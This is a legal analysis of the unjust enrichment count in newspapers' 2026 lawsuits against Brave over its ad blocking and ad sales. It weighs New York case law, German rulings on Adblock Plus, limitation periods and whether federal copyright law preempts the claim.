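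Some of those users would have blocked the newspapers' ads anyway, as Brave suggested in its 2016 reply to the publishers. Cha cited figures, reported by PPC Land, that more than 1 billion people browse with aggressive ad blocking. Even if that figure is too high, other ad blockers are clearly common. If Brave shut down, many of its users would presumably install one of them, and the newspapers would get nothing from those people.

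To connect Brave's revenue with the blocking, the newspapers have to argue that people choose Brave because they dislike ads. But the people who dislike ads the most are also the most likely to have found another blocker without Brave, so stronger evidence that blocking brought Brave its users makes it harder for the newspapers to prove that Brave deprived them of those users' ad views. Their most useful witnesses would be people who came to Brave for its blocking but would never have installed a blocker in another browser.

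The newspapers might reply that taking something is not usually excused because somebody else would have taken it. Restitution also does not require the plaintiff's loss to equal the defendant's gain. Both points would be strong if Brave had taken the newspapers' property. They are weaker when the claim rests on lost advertising, because the newspapers then have to show that they would have been better off without Brave.

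### How close the newspapers and Brave must be

Even if the newspapers link their loss to Brave's gain, they must also show a close enough relationship with Brave. New York law does not require privity, meaning a direct contract or similar legal tie, but a claim fails if the connection is "too attenuated".

*Sperry v Crompton Corp* (Graffeo, 2007) applied this rule to a tyre buyer, Paul Sperry, who accused several chemical companies of fixing the prices of substances used to make rubber. He alleged that tyre manufacturers had overpaid for these chemicals and passed the extra cost on to their customers. The Court of Appeals found the connection between a tyre buyer and the chemical companies "simply too attenuated" for unjust enrichment, even though Sperry claimed that the companies had gained at his expense.

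Five years later, in *Georgia Malone & Co., Inc. v Rieder* (Graffeo, 2012), the court applied the rule to two competitors. Malone, a real estate firm, had prepared confidential research on some Manhattan apartment buildings for a developer. The developer pulled out of a $70 million purchase and refused to pay Malone its $875,000 commission. According to Malone, people connected with the developer then sold the research to a rival broker, Rosewood, for $150,000. Rosewood found another buyer and earned a $500,000 commission.

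The court dismissed Malone's claim against Rosewood by five votes to two. Malone had alleged that Rosewood knew who had produced the research, but the majority held that "mere knowledge" was not enough on those facts, because the two firms "had no dealings with each other". The majority worried that a different rule would force businesses to investigate their trading partners' relationships with other companies. It accepted that leaving Malone unpaid seemed unfair, but noted that Malone could still pursue the developer.

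Brave will probably rely heavily on this decision. Like Malone and Rosewood, the newspapers and Brave compete for the same kind of business, and neither has hired the other or bought anything from it. The only party that deals with both is the reader, who gets an article from the newspaper and a browser from Brave.

The newspapers can show that Brave knows about them. *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers* (2016) reported that Brave responded to the joint protest letter, which called its plan "blatantly illegal", the day it arrived. The 17 publishers behind the letter represented 1,200 newspapers, according to MarTech's *Newspapers try to block Brave browser’s ad-substitution business model*. The newspapers are therefore in a better position than Mandarin, which could not show that Wildenstein had heard of it. But Rosewood knew about Malone too, and an exchange of hostile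 letters is weak evidence of a business relationship.

The newspapers' better argument is that Brave's role differs from Rosewood's. Rosewood bought the research from someone else, and Malone did not implicate it in the developer's alleged wrongdoing. Brave's own software stops the newspapers' ads from loading. The court's worry about forcing companies to investigate other people's contracts also has little force here, because Brave knows without investigating that its browser blocks ads on newspaper sites. A judge could accept this distinction without departing from the majority's decision.

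Chief Judge Lippman's dissent in *Georgia Malone* would help the newspapers more, but it binds no court. Lippman argued that requiring mutual dealings came too close to requiring privity, which the court had said was unnecessary. In Lippman's view, it was enough that Rosewood knew it was profiting from a competitor's work. The dissent cited two earlier decisions in which plaintiffs had won without dealing directly with the defendant.

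One was *Simonds v Simonds* (1978), in which a man's first wife recovered part of the life insurance money that had gone to his second wife, who had done nothing wrong. The case helps the newspapers because the money came from a third party, as Brave's does. But the first wife had a claim to the insurance under an agreement with her former husband, whereas the newspapers had no prior claim to what Brave's advertisers paid. In the other case, *Bradkin v Leverton* (1970), the defendant profited from business contacts that the plaintiff had supplied. The majority in *Georgia Malone* distinguished *Bradkin* because the defendant was an officer of a company that had a contract with the plaintiff. The newspapers have no similar contract with anyone at Brave.

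Later decisions leave some room to argue about how close the relationship has to be. In the 2014 case, the First Department held that *Georgia Malone* had not changed the law and that a plaintiff only needs to describe a relationship that "could have caused reliance or inducement" (quoted in New York Appellate Digest). The next year, according to the Commercial Division Blog (2015), the same court used similar words in *Schroeder v. Pinterest* when it upheld the dismissal of a claim whose complaint showed no relationship or connection between the parties.

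The newspapers could try to meet this standard by arguing that they rely on browsers to display the whole page. They send out each article expecting its ads to load, and Brave's browser requests the article in the same way as any other. But newspapers have known for years that some browsers block ads. The Times protested about Brave's blocking in 2016 and continued to serve pages to Brave users, so it would now find it hard to claim that it expected its ads to appear.

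Brave's crawler also allegedly visits the newspapers' sites to collect articles, which would be direct contact between the two sides. The newspapers could cite this as a dealing between the companies, but the fifth count would then start to depend on the copying they have tried to keep out of it.

Under these decisions, Brave has the better argument about closeness, and this may be its best chance to defeat the claim early. In federal court, a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and a judge need not accept legal conclusions without supporting facts. The newspapers can add detail about how Brave's software works, but they would struggle to allege dealings with Brave because none took place.

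In *Sperry*, Graffeo also rejected the claim because the plaintiff could not use unjust enrichment to get around limits that state legislators had placed on another type of lawsuit. Federal judges raise a related objection when a plaintiff adds unjust enrichment to claims based on the same conduct. In *McTyere et al v. Apple, Inc*, two customers sued Apple because films and music they had "bought" could later disappear from their libraries. Vilardo (2023) quoted the Court of Appeals' warning that unjust enrichment is "not a catchall cause of action" for plaintiffs whose other claims have failed, but let the claim proceed alongside the customers' consumer protection claims. He noted that federal judges disagreed about when such a claim was a duplicate. The newspapers' fifth count is less open to this objection, because none of their other four counts is about blocking ads.

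### Whether California law could apply

The newspapers rely on New York law, but Brave has its head office in San Francisco and could argue for California law. A federal court hearing a state-law claim follows the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. Under New York's rules, the court first decides whether the competing laws differ in a way that matters to the case. If they don't, it applies New York law. Otherwise, it generally considers which state has the greater interest in the dispute, including where the defendant acted and where the plaintiff suffered its loss. Brave designed its browser and runs its business from California, while the Times and the Daily News would have suffered their losses in New York.

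Often nobody raises the question of which state's law applies. Apple is also a California company, and Vilardo applied New York's unjust enrichment test to it without discussing whether California's should govern. When both sides argue under New York law, a New York court will normally accept that.

California law looks somewhat worse for the newspapers than New York law. California courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a claim in its own right or only a reason to order restitution under some other claim. The newspapers would avoid *Sperry* and *Georgia Malone*, which are New York decisions, but they would face the Ninth Circuit ruling in which website owners lost a claim against Google over advertising. Brave may still see no reason to ask for California law, because its defence benefits so much from the New York cases on how close the parties' relationship must be.

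The second lawsuit could also involve Illinois and Florida law, because the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel would have incurred their losses in those states. Florida's courts generally require the plaintiff to have conferred a benefit directly on the defendant. The Sentinel would struggle to show that, because the money it is seeking came from advertisers.

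## Would it be unjust for Brave to keep the money?

If the newspapers show that Brave gained advertising revenue at their expense, they must still persuade a judge that it would be "against equity and good conscience" for Brave to keep it, the third part of New York's test. Equity is the branch of law that judges developed to reach fair results where the ordinary rules gave no remedy. The Court of Appeals has tied this broad-sounding phrase to a short list of considerations and treats the doctrine as narrow.

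### What judges weigh

The list comes from a case about film censorship. A Paramount company had paid New York $128,322.50 in film licence fees over six years, and it wanted the money back after the courts struck down the licensing law. Breitel (1972), in *Paramount Film Distr. v. State of NY*, wrote that judges generally consider four things:

- whether the defendant received the benefit because of a mistake of fact or law
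- whether the defendant still has the benefit
- whether the defendant has otherwise changed its position
- whether the defendant's conduct was fraudulent or tortious (a tort is a civil wrong such as trespass)

The court ruled four to three that Paramount could recover only the small share of the fees it had paid under protest. The state had long since spent the money on the licensing programme and had committed no tort in collecting it. The dissenters thought fair dealing required the state to return money it had collected under a void law.

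Half a century later, Wilson (2022) applied the same list in *Columbia Mem. Hosp. v Hinds*. A Berkshire Hathaway company had bought a malpractice insurer for $2.5 billion, and the money was to go to the policyholders, who owned the insurer. Several medical employers claimed their employees' shares because the employers had paid the premiums. Another New York appeals court had accepted that argument in 2019, but all seven judges of the Court of Appeals rejected it. The employers had received the insurance they wanted in return for the premiums, and state law gave the sale money to the policyholders. Wilson added that the employers could have written contracts assigning the money to themselves, and that their failure to do so did not make the outcome unfair.

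Brave does fairly well on these considerations. Nobody paid it by mistake, since its advertisers bought ads and got them. It no longer has all the money, because it paid part of it to Rewards members and presumably spent much of the rest on running the company. But Breitel gave weight to such spending where the two sides were "equally innocent", and the newspapers would say Brave carried on for a decade knowing that publishers objected. The newspapers also compare Brave to a burglar, but they are referring to its use of their articles, and none of their other counts treats ad blocking as a wrong.

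The newspapers don't have to prove that Brave did anything wrongful. In February 2014 the Second Department, the state appeals court that covers Brooklyn and Queens, revived an unjust enrichment claim against a defendant that had done nothing wrongful, according to the Commercial Division Blog's *Unjust Enrichment Claim Viable Even Though Defendant Committed No Wrongful Act* (2014). But without a wrong or a mistake to point to, the newspapers need another reason why Brave's money should go to them.

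### Blocking ads and profiting from the blocking

The newspapers probably consider it unjust for Brave to keep the money because Brave makes a business of blocking ads. A reader who blocks ads changes only their own screen and earns nothing from it. Brave removes other companies' ads from the pages that millions of readers see, then charges its own advertisers to reach those readers, while the newspapers pay for the reporting. The publishers' lawyers made part of this argument in their 2016 letter, when they accused Brave of seeking a profit "without investing a penny in creating that content", as Motherboard quoted them. The rest is an inference from how the newspapers have framed the count.

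The newspapers could also argue that Brave undermines both of the ways they get paid. A newspaper that loses advertising can try to charge readers instead, but Brave also offers a setting that gets readers past paywalls, which is the subject of the fourth count. That would make Brave's conduct look worse, although the setting is optional and many Brave users presumably never turn it on.

Brave has made only some of its likely arguments in public, and none in answer to the fifth count. Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026) reports that Brave answered the 2026 lawsuits by saying it does what every search engine does, which is a defence of copying articles into an index. In its 2025 complaint against News Corp, Brave Software warned that News Corp's view of copyright could leave people with only Google and Microsoft's Bing to search with. Neither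 argument concerns advertising. Brave came closest to the present issue in its 2016 reply to the publishers, reported by Poynter, where it defended a browser's freedom to block any part of a page.

Brave would probably build on that reply by arguing that its users chose the browser, that nobody is obliged to look at a website's ads, and that companies may lawfully compete for people's attention. Brave does not appear to have made the last two arguments publicly.

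Users' choice of Brave is a good answer to a complaint about blocking, but a weaker defense of Brave's own ads. People who install Brave can reasonably expect it to remove ads from websites, but they may not expect the full-screen ads it shows in new tabs by default. Even if a user feels misled about those ads, that grievance is the user's and does not show that the money belongs to the Times.

It is hard to dispute that individual readers don't owe a site a view of its ads, just as someone who throws away the advertising supplement in a printed newspaper owes the publisher nothing. This is less obvious for a business. A newsagent might, for example, remove the supplements at customers' request and also rent out poster space on the shop wall. If hardly anyone comes for that service, the newspaper seems to have no grounds to complain about the poster rent. Its complaint is more understandable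 if the shop draws most of its customers by promising to remove the supplements and charges more for posters because of the crowd. A real newsagent would probably have a supply contract that forbade this, but Brave has no such contract with the newspapers.

The competition argument is probably Brave's best. Businesses take customers and advertisers from each other all the time, and the loser has no right to the winner's revenue just because it lost. The newspapers would answer that Brave also stops a competitor's ads from reaching people. That answer has some force, since ordinary competitors don't control whether their rivals' ads load. But it describes interference with a competitor. New York has separate torts for unlawful interference, and the newspapers have not pleaded them over the ads.

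Brave can also argue that ad blocking benefits the public. *Is It Reasonable to Block Unreasonable Advertisements* (Steele, 2019) made that case for ads that carry malicious software, track people, slow down their computers or imitate a page's download button. But Steele limited the argument to obtrusive ads and cited a survey in which 77% of Americans found some kinds of online ad acceptable. Brave's default setting does not sort ads by how annoying they are, so it also removes small, silent ones that come from other companies' servers. Brave would answer that it objects to tracking.

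In 2016 the EFF went further than Steele and opposed banning even ad replacement, partly because it thought ad blockers pushed publishers to show better ads. This supports Brave, but a court could allow a product and still decide that its maker should share the proceeds.

Finally, the newspapers could have done more to protect themselves. They could serve ads from their own sites, which Brave's default setting mostly allows, or refuse to show articles to people who block ads. Wilson's remark about the medical employers suggests that a judge may hold their failure to do so against them. But in a survey that Steele cited, 74% of people who were refused articles in this way left the site, so the newspapers could fairly say that refusing readers is a poor remedy.

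On the whole, Brave has the better fairness argument for ads in search results and new tabs, which it shows in its own products. The newspapers' argument is stronger for notification ads, which can appear over their articles.

### How courts have treated ad blocking itself

American courts offer little guidance on whether ad blocking is lawful. Steele found that nobody had challenged ad blockers in a US court by 2019. The fullest rulings come from Germany, where the publisher Axel Springer has spent years suing Eyeo, the company behind the browser extension Adblock Plus. Eyeo keeps a "whitelist" of ads that it considers acceptable and lets through, and it charges large advertisers for a place on the list.

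Springer first argued that this was unfair competition. An appeals court in Cologne accepted the blocking but objected to the paid whitelist. The American newspapers want to draw a similar line between blocking ads and making money from it. On 19 April 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that neither practice was unfair, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster's *German Federal Court*. The judges held that Eyeo did not interfere directly with Springer's ads, because using the program was the internet user's "autonomous decision", according to AFP's *German court rules that ad blockers are legal* (2018). DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* (2018) noted that Springer was the latest of several German media companies to sue over ad blocking and lose.

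Brave could use that reasoning, but its product differs from Eyeo's in two ways. First, *Germany's top court rules ad blockers legal* (Bushell-Embling, 2018) reported that the court relied on people having to seek out and install Adblock Plus themselves. People also have to install Brave, but some may want it for its speed or its search engine and get the ad blocking along with it. Second, when an advertiser pays Eyeo, the ad appears on the publisher's page and the publisher still earns something from it, whereas an ad bought from Brave appears somewhere else and earns the publisher nothing.

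*Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law* (Henrich, 2020) describes a second ruling by the German court, from October 2019, which overturned a decision in favour of Adblock Plus. The court again found no unfair competition, but it thought the lower court had left questions about cartel law unanswered.

Springer then made a copyright claim, arguing that the code of its web pages is a computer program and that Adblock Plus unlawfully alters the program when it changes how a page runs in the browser. Two courts in Hamburg rejected this claim, the second in 2023, according to *Copyright*, a report by the German technology news site Heise. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the 2023 ruling and sent the case back.

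FSFE (2025), a European group that promotes free software, explained that a browser can turn a page's code into bytecode, a set of intermediate instructions, and then into code that the computer runs. It said the judges thought that the law might protect the bytecode as a program, and that a blocker that altered it might infringe the publisher's rights. According to the official summary of the Bundesgerichtshof's *Werbeblocker IV* (2025) judgment, courts may assume that something qualifies for protection without deciding the point, if there would be no infringement even then. But the judges were not satisfied that the Hamburg court could rule out infringement on the facts it had found. The Hamburg court does not appear to have ruled again since then.

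Neither German dispute settles the New York claim, because German decisions do not bind an American judge and these concern different questions. In 2018 the judges decided whether Eyeo's practices were unfair under a German competition statute, not who should keep a particular sum of advertising money. The Second Department's 2014 decision suggests that a plaintiff in New York can sometimes recover a gain that came from lawful conduct, so even an American ruling that ad blocking is legal might not end the fifth count. The 2025 judgment is even less useful to the newspapers, because Springer's theory depends on copyright and the newspapers have said that this count does not depend on copying. A judge in Manhattan might still find the 2018 reasoning about users' choice persuasive.

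Brave might also invoke Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the federal Communications Act, which shields companies from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to material that is obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A judge would have to decide whether ordinary newspaper ads count as objectionable, given that the other items on the list are much worse.

The judge would also have to decide whether the newspapers are in fact suing over the blocking. They would say that they want the money from Brave's ad sales, and that selling ads doesn't restrict anyone's access. But they cannot completely separate the ad sales from the blocking, because only the blocking costs them money. The more they rely on the blocking to show their loss, the easier it is for Brave to claim the protection. Brave does not appear to have raised this defence publicly.

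### The rule against catch-all claims

Brave can also invoke the Court of Appeals' warning, in *Corsello v Verizon N.Y., Inc* (Smith, 2012), against using unjust enrichment as a fallback for failed claims. Many years before the suit, Verizon's predecessor had attached a box to the wall of a Brooklyn apartment building and used it to connect telephone customers in other buildings. The owners received nothing for this and sued for the taking of their property, trespass, deception and unjust enrichment.

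The court let the property claim go ahead but dismissed the unjust enrichment claim. Smith reasoned that unjust enrichment would only duplicate the owners' other claims if those succeeded, and could not cure their defects if they were defective. Smith reserved unjust enrichment for "unusual situations" in which the defendant has not broken a contract or committed a recognised tort but still has an obligation to the plaintiff.

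The newspapers' fifth count does not duplicate their other four, but Smith also ruled out a claim that "replaces" an ordinary contract or tort claim, and the newspapers are more vulnerable to that objection. In 2016 the publishers threatened to sue Brave for misappropriation and unfair competition. Steele discussed another possible claim, tortious interference, which means wrongly disrupting someone else's contract. In New York a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant caused somebody to break a contract, and an advertiser whose ad fails to load hasn't broken one. Brave can argue that the newspapers turned to unjust enrichment because they could not prove a tort.

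The newspapers can use Smith's own words to reply that if the claim exists for cases in which the defendant has committed no recognised tort, a court can't reject it merely because Brave committed none. This is a reasonable reading, but the newspapers would still have to explain why Brave owes them the money. Smith's typical example is a defendant who, without doing anything wrong, "has received money to which he or she is not entitled". That would fit someone who received a bank transfer meant for another account, but it doesn't fit Brave well, because the advertisers meant to pay Brave.

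The facts of *Corsello* don't help the newspapers either. Verizon used a wall that undeniably belonged to the plaintiffs, and the court still told them to rely on their property claims. The newspapers want to recover for unjust enrichment without identifying any property of theirs that Brave used.

### Contracts that cover the same ground

A contract that covers the disputed subject usually rules out a claim of unjust enrichment, because a court will enforce what the parties agreed instead of deciding what is fair. In a 2016 ruling quoted by the Commercial Division Blog, a New York trial judge saw "nothing unjust" in holding business people to a contract they had negotiated with lawyers' help.

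No advertising contract between Brave and the newspapers has come to light, but Brave may not need one. In 2023 the First Department applied the rule in favour of defendants who had not signed the contract, according to New York Appellate Digest's *An Unjust Enrichment Cause of Action Is Not Available* (2023). Newspaper websites have terms of use, and subscribers accept further terms when they sign up. If any of those terms deal with ad blocking, Brave could argue that a contract already covers the matter and that the newspapers should enforce it against their readers. The argument would be much weaker if the terms were general and didn't mention ads.

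The wording of the terms could matter a good deal. Steele distinguished between two kinds. If a website permits people to view its pages only on condition that they don't block ads, someone who blocks them may be copying the page without permission. If it only makes readers promise not to block ads, someone who does has broken a contract but has not infringed copyright. The first kind of term would lead the newspapers back to a copyright claim, and the second would support Brave's argument that a contract covers the matter.

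The newspapers might claim that Brave itself accepted their terms by visiting their sites. That would help them show a relationship with Brave, but it would also give them a contract to sue on, so they would probably lose the unjust enrichment claim.

### The ten-year delay

The Times signed the publishers' letter in April 2016 and sued Brave in November 2026. Given this delay, Brave could argue that the legal time limit has passed, or it could rely on laches, a defence against plaintiffs whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. Brave isn't known to have done either yet.

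New York's legislature has not set a time limit for unjust enrichment. Courts have generally allowed three years when a plaintiff wants money and six when it wants an equitable remedy. Brave would argue for three years, since the newspapers want its revenue. The newspapers could argue for six by citing Breitel, who called unjust enrichment "undoubtedly equitable". Three years would reach back to November 2023 and six to November 2020. New York also applies another state's time limit to some claims by out-of-state plaintiffs, which could shorten a six-year period for the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel.

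The start of the limitations period could matter more than its length. Brave would like a court to see its conduct as one business decision, made years ago, with continuing effects. Part of *Corsello* shows how that view can defeat a claim. The building's owners accused Verizon of deceiving them about their right to payment, and the court held that they were injured when they relied on the deception and did not demand payment or removal of the box. They sued too late on that claim, even though the box was still on the wall.

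The newspapers can reply that Brave acts again each time its browser blocks an ad, and receives new money each time it sells one. New York courts accept that each repeated act can start a new limitations period, but not that the lasting effects of a single act can. The newspapers probably have the better argument, because Brave could not have been enriched in 2016 by an ad it sold in 2025. If a court agrees, they would lose only their claim to the older revenue.

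The newspapers could not easily recover the older revenue by arguing that Brave hid what it was doing. In *Corsello* the court refused to extend the time limit for the deception claim because the owners had not alleged a separate deception that kept them from suing on time. Brave also announced its plans publicly in 2016, and the Times protested within months.

Laches is less likely to defeat the whole claim. Courts don't usually apply it to a claim for money that the plaintiff brought within the time limit. Where it does apply, Brave would have to show that the delay harmed it. Brave could argue that it spent years building its advertising business while the newspapers did nothing. The newspapers would answer that Brave knew about their objections and took the risk.

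Even if the delay gives Brave no formal defence, it could affect a judge's view of what is fair. Breitel held Paramount's silence against it, since a large company with its own lawyers would surely have protested if it thought the fees illegal. The Times is in a better position because it did protest, but its protest was about a plan to put Brave's ads into the newspapers' own pages. Brave now sells its ads elsewhere, and if the newspapers said nothing about that arrangement between 2019 and 2026, Brave can argue that they accepted it. Any letters they sent Brave about its newer ads would therefore be valuable evidence.

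## Does federal copyright law displace the claim?

The federal Copyright Act may block the unjust enrichment claim against Brave before a judge considers its merits. The Act stops states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and in the past year judges in Manhattan have used that rule to dismiss two unjust enrichment claims about online content. Brave will almost certainly cite the rule in a motion to dismiss.

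### The test in section 301

Section 301 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 301) has applied since 1978. It makes federal law the only source of rights "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights" of a copyright owner. A court asks two questions, and if the answer to both is yes, the Act preempts the state-law claim:

1. Does the claim concern the kind of work that copyright covers, such as writing, pictures, music or film? Courts call this the subject matter requirement.
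2. Does the claim assert a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's rights? Those are the rights to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies of it, perform it and display it. Courts call this the general scope requirement.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reads the subject matter requirement broadly, and its published rulings bind the judges in Manhattan. In *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022), it explained that a work of the right type meets the requirement even if copyright doesn't protect it, for instance because it isn't original enough. Otherwise a state could restrict material that Congress had left free for anyone to use.

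Under the general scope requirement, the Second Circuit asks whether an act that "would, by itself, infringe" a copyright could also violate the state-law right. If so, the claim survives only if the plaintiff must also prove an extra element beyond copying or display that makes the claim different in kind from a copyright claim. Breach of a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that business partners owe each other, is an extra element, and so is breach of a confidential relationship. The defendant's knowledge or intent is not, because it only narrows the claim.

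### Why enrichment is not an extra element

The leading decision on unjust enrichment concerns the war film *The Thin Red Line*. Gerard Rubin put more than $6 million into Briarpatch, a partnership that developed films and plays. The two men who ran it, Robert Geisler and John Roberdeau, used Rubin's money to buy the film rights to James Jones's novel of the same name and to pay Terrence Malick for a screenplay. They then sold the rights to Phoenix Pictures and kept the proceeds. Phoenix finished the film and made a substantial profit. Rubin and Briarpatch sued Phoenix for unjust enrichment, arguing that it had made the film without Briarpatch's permission and without paying the partnership.

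In *Briarpatch Limited, L.P. v. Phoenix Pictures, Inc*, Cardamone (2004) identified the conduct that was supposed to satisfy each of the three parts of New York's test. Making the film was supposed to show both that Phoenix had gained at Briarpatch's expense and that keeping the gain would be unfair. But making a film from someone else's novel and screenplay is adaptation, which infringes copyright by itself. The remaining part, enrichment, is an additional requirement because a copyright owner doesn't have to prove that an infringer profited. Cardamone held that this requirement does not change the claim's "fundamental nature", so the Copyright Act preempted the claim.

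The plaintiffs also accused Phoenix of helping Geisler and Roberdeau betray the partnership. The Act did not preempt those claims, because they required proof of a breach of fiduciary duty. The court left open a separate unjust enrichment claim against Geisler and Roberdeau's own company, since it did not yet know what theory the plaintiffs would use. So the decision does not rule out every unjust enrichment claim involving a copyrighted work, and the newspapers can insist that the judge consider the specific conduct they allege.

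That conduct consists of ad blocking and ad sales. The newspapers cite the blocking to show their loss, and both together to show that Brave's gain is unfair. Selling a sponsored image for a new tab does not infringe the copyright in a news article. If a court applies Cardamone's method to the fifth count, the outcome therefore depends mostly on whether blocking a page's ads is the kind of act that copyright governs.

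### Claims about lyrics, training data and scraping

Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused LyricFind of copying the transcriptions and licensing them to Google, which showed them in its search results and so drew visitors away from Genius. Genius only had a license to the lyrics from music publishers, and it sued under state law, with claims including breach of contract, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. In 2020, a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed the whole case as preempted.

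Genius dropped the unjust enrichment claim on appeal, so the Second Circuit ruled only on the contract and unfair competition claims. It held that the Act preempted both, in a summary order that lawyers may cite but that does not bind later courts. Genius argued that it wanted to protect the time and labour it put into collecting lyrics. But in its complaint it had repeatedly accused the defendants of misappropriating "content", and the judges concluded that the case was about the content. Genius had also alleged bad faith, but this did not change the outcome.

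That is a warning to the newspapers, whose complaints are mostly about taking articles. But Genius lost visitors because Google displayed something it had allegedly copied, while the loss in the newspapers' fifth count occurs because Brave's browser doesn't display something.

The same order discusses an exception for "hot news", which comes from the Associated Press's suit against a rival news agency, decided by the Supreme Court in 1918. The exception covers a direct competitor that free-rides on time-sensitive information somebody else paid to gather. Brave takes no news when it blocks an ad, so the newspapers could use the exception only if they based the count on their reporting, which they say they are not doing.

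Ziff Davis, which owns more than 45 publications and internet brands, including CNET and Mashable, failed in its claim against OpenAI over AI training. The company accepted that its articles met the subject matter requirement. It argued that its claim had an extra element because it objected to OpenAI's "use" of the articles to develop new technology, as distinct from their reproduction. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, found the distinction unpersuasive because the claim was still that OpenAI had used copyrighted works without authorization, and courts had uniformly treated such claims as equivalent to copyright.

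Stein's reasoning covers unjust enrichment claims "related to the use of copyrighted material". It would apply directly if the newspapers were claiming a share of what Brave earned from their articles, but it applies much less clearly to money Brave earned from keeping ads off a page.

In April 2025 Stein dismissed with prejudice the claims of unfair competition by misappropriation in the newspapers' litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). He later quoted that decision's account of preemption when he ruled against Ziff Davis.

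A more recent Manhattan decision involved Reddit, which sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI answer engine Perplexity for collecting its users' posts from Google's search results. On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, MLex (2026) reported. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he held that both claims were really about unauthorized reproduction, and that getting around Google's bot detection was not an extra element. So the newspapers probably couldn't save their fifth count by tying it to the browser setting that gets readers past paywalls.

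Four months earlier, Judge Trina Thompson, a federal judge in California, had ruled the other way in Reddit's suit against Anthropic over AI training. She held that the Act did not preempt Reddit's unjust enrichment claim, because Reddit alleged more than unpaid copying. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026), Reddit also alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, broken contractual limits on access and misrepresented its compliance. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, at least on the bypassing of safeguards, and a judge in Manhattan will probably find Engelmayer's more persuasive. But the newspapers' fifth count does not depend on Thompson being right about scraping. It differs from both of Reddit's claims because Brave could commit the alleged wrong without taking any content.

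### Google's banners on other people's websites

None of these cases concerned advertising on a web page. The closest appeals court decision on that subject is the Ninth Circuit's *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC* (Wallace, 2024), which is also the decision most useful to Brave.

Between March 2018 and April 2020, people who opened a website through Google's Search App on an Android phone saw a strip across the bottom of the page, with text such as "VIEW 15 RELATED PAGES". If they tapped a button, the strip expanded into banners for other websites. The banners covered up to 80% of the screen and darkened the rest. Google's algorithms generated them without the website owners' permission. On the site of a business called Best Carpet Values, the links sometimes led to direct competitors or to negative news stories about its owner.

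Best Carpet Values and another website owner sued Google on behalf of everyone affected, claiming unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's personal property) under California law. They said Google had occupied "valuable space" on their sites, had all the benefits of advertising there and should have paid for it. The trial judge, Edward Davila, let most of the case go ahead. He reasoned that the owners wanted Google to display their sites without the banners, and weren't accusing it of infringing any right to reproduce or display them.

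The Ninth Circuit took an early appeal and ordered Davila to dismiss the case. The trespass claim failed for lack of a property right. On unjust enrichment, Wallace applied the same two-step test as the Second Circuit.

Both sides accepted that websites are the kind of work copyright covers. The owners tried to avoid the subject matter requirement by arguing that their claim concerned "advertising space" and not the websites. Wallace relied instead on their complaint, which objected to banners placed on copies of their pages.

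On the general scope requirement, Wallace thought Davila should have examined the right that the owners were asserting instead of what Google did. The owners wanted to control how their pages appeared on a screen. That could be the right to display a work or, because the banners changed the look of the page, the right to make derivative works (new versions of an existing work). Copyright law covers both, so the court didn't have to choose.

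The owners' claim also lacked an extra element. Covering part of a page resembled overlaying and editing images, which the Ninth Circuit had already treated as making a derivative work. Google's financial benefit did not supply one, because copyright law already lets an owner recover an infringer's profits. The owners finally argued that Google had permission to show their pages but had exceeded it by adding banners. Wallace answered that they had not identified any conditions on that permission.

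Brave's conduct is like Google's in some ways and unlike it in others:

| | Google's Search App | Brave's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the page | Covered part of it but removed nothing | Stops most ads from loading and hides the gaps |
| Where the company's own promotions appear | On top of the page | Mostly in search results, new tabs and a news feed; notifications can appear over the page |
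| What the plaintiffs want | Payment for the space Google used | The ad revenue Brave earned while blocking |
| Role of the user | Opened a page in an app built into Android | Installed a browser that blocks ads by default |
| Permission to show the page | Not disputed | Not disputed in the fifth count |
| State law | California | New York |

The placement of the ads favours the newspapers. The website owners complained about what appeared on their pages, but most of Brave's ads appear elsewhere, such as in a new tab. A newspaper that objects to a sponsored image there is not trying to control how its article looks.

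The effect on the page favours Brave, because Brave changes what loads, whereas Google left the owners' pages intact underneath the banners. If objecting to a banner over a page amounts to claiming control of the page's display, so does insisting that the page appear with its ads. Wallace also observed that whether a page has any advertising space depends partly on the user's choices. He made the remark about trespass, but Brave would surely quote it. The newspapers could reply that the missing ads are not part of their articles. The ads usually belong to advertisers, come from other companies' servers and change from one visit to the next.

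A New York court doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but it may find the decision persuasive, especially since Wallace relied partly on Second Circuit cases, including *Briarpatch*. However, Wallace criticized Davila for concentrating on Google's conduct, whereas the Second Circuit's test refers to conduct, specifically an act that would infringe copyright by itself. The newspapers can argue that a browser doesn't infringe copyright by failing to request an ad.

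Brave could try to move both cases to California, where federal judges would have to follow the Ninth Circuit on preemption, but it would probably have trouble doing so. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to send a similar case to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). The publishers of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post had brought that case against Perplexity, which is also a San Francisco company.

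### Does the count really need no copying?

The newspapers answer that the fifth count "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution", as Rijo quotes them. This is not quite true technically, because every browser must copy a page to show it. But the newspapers willingly send that copy from their servers, and nobody claims that opening an article is wrongful.

A bigger problem is that the quoted words omit two rights that copyright protects, display and adaptation. Those are the rights on which the website owners lost to Google. If the newspapers mean that Brave wronged them by showing their articles without the ads, they could still be asserting a copyright owner's right even if they disclaim copying.

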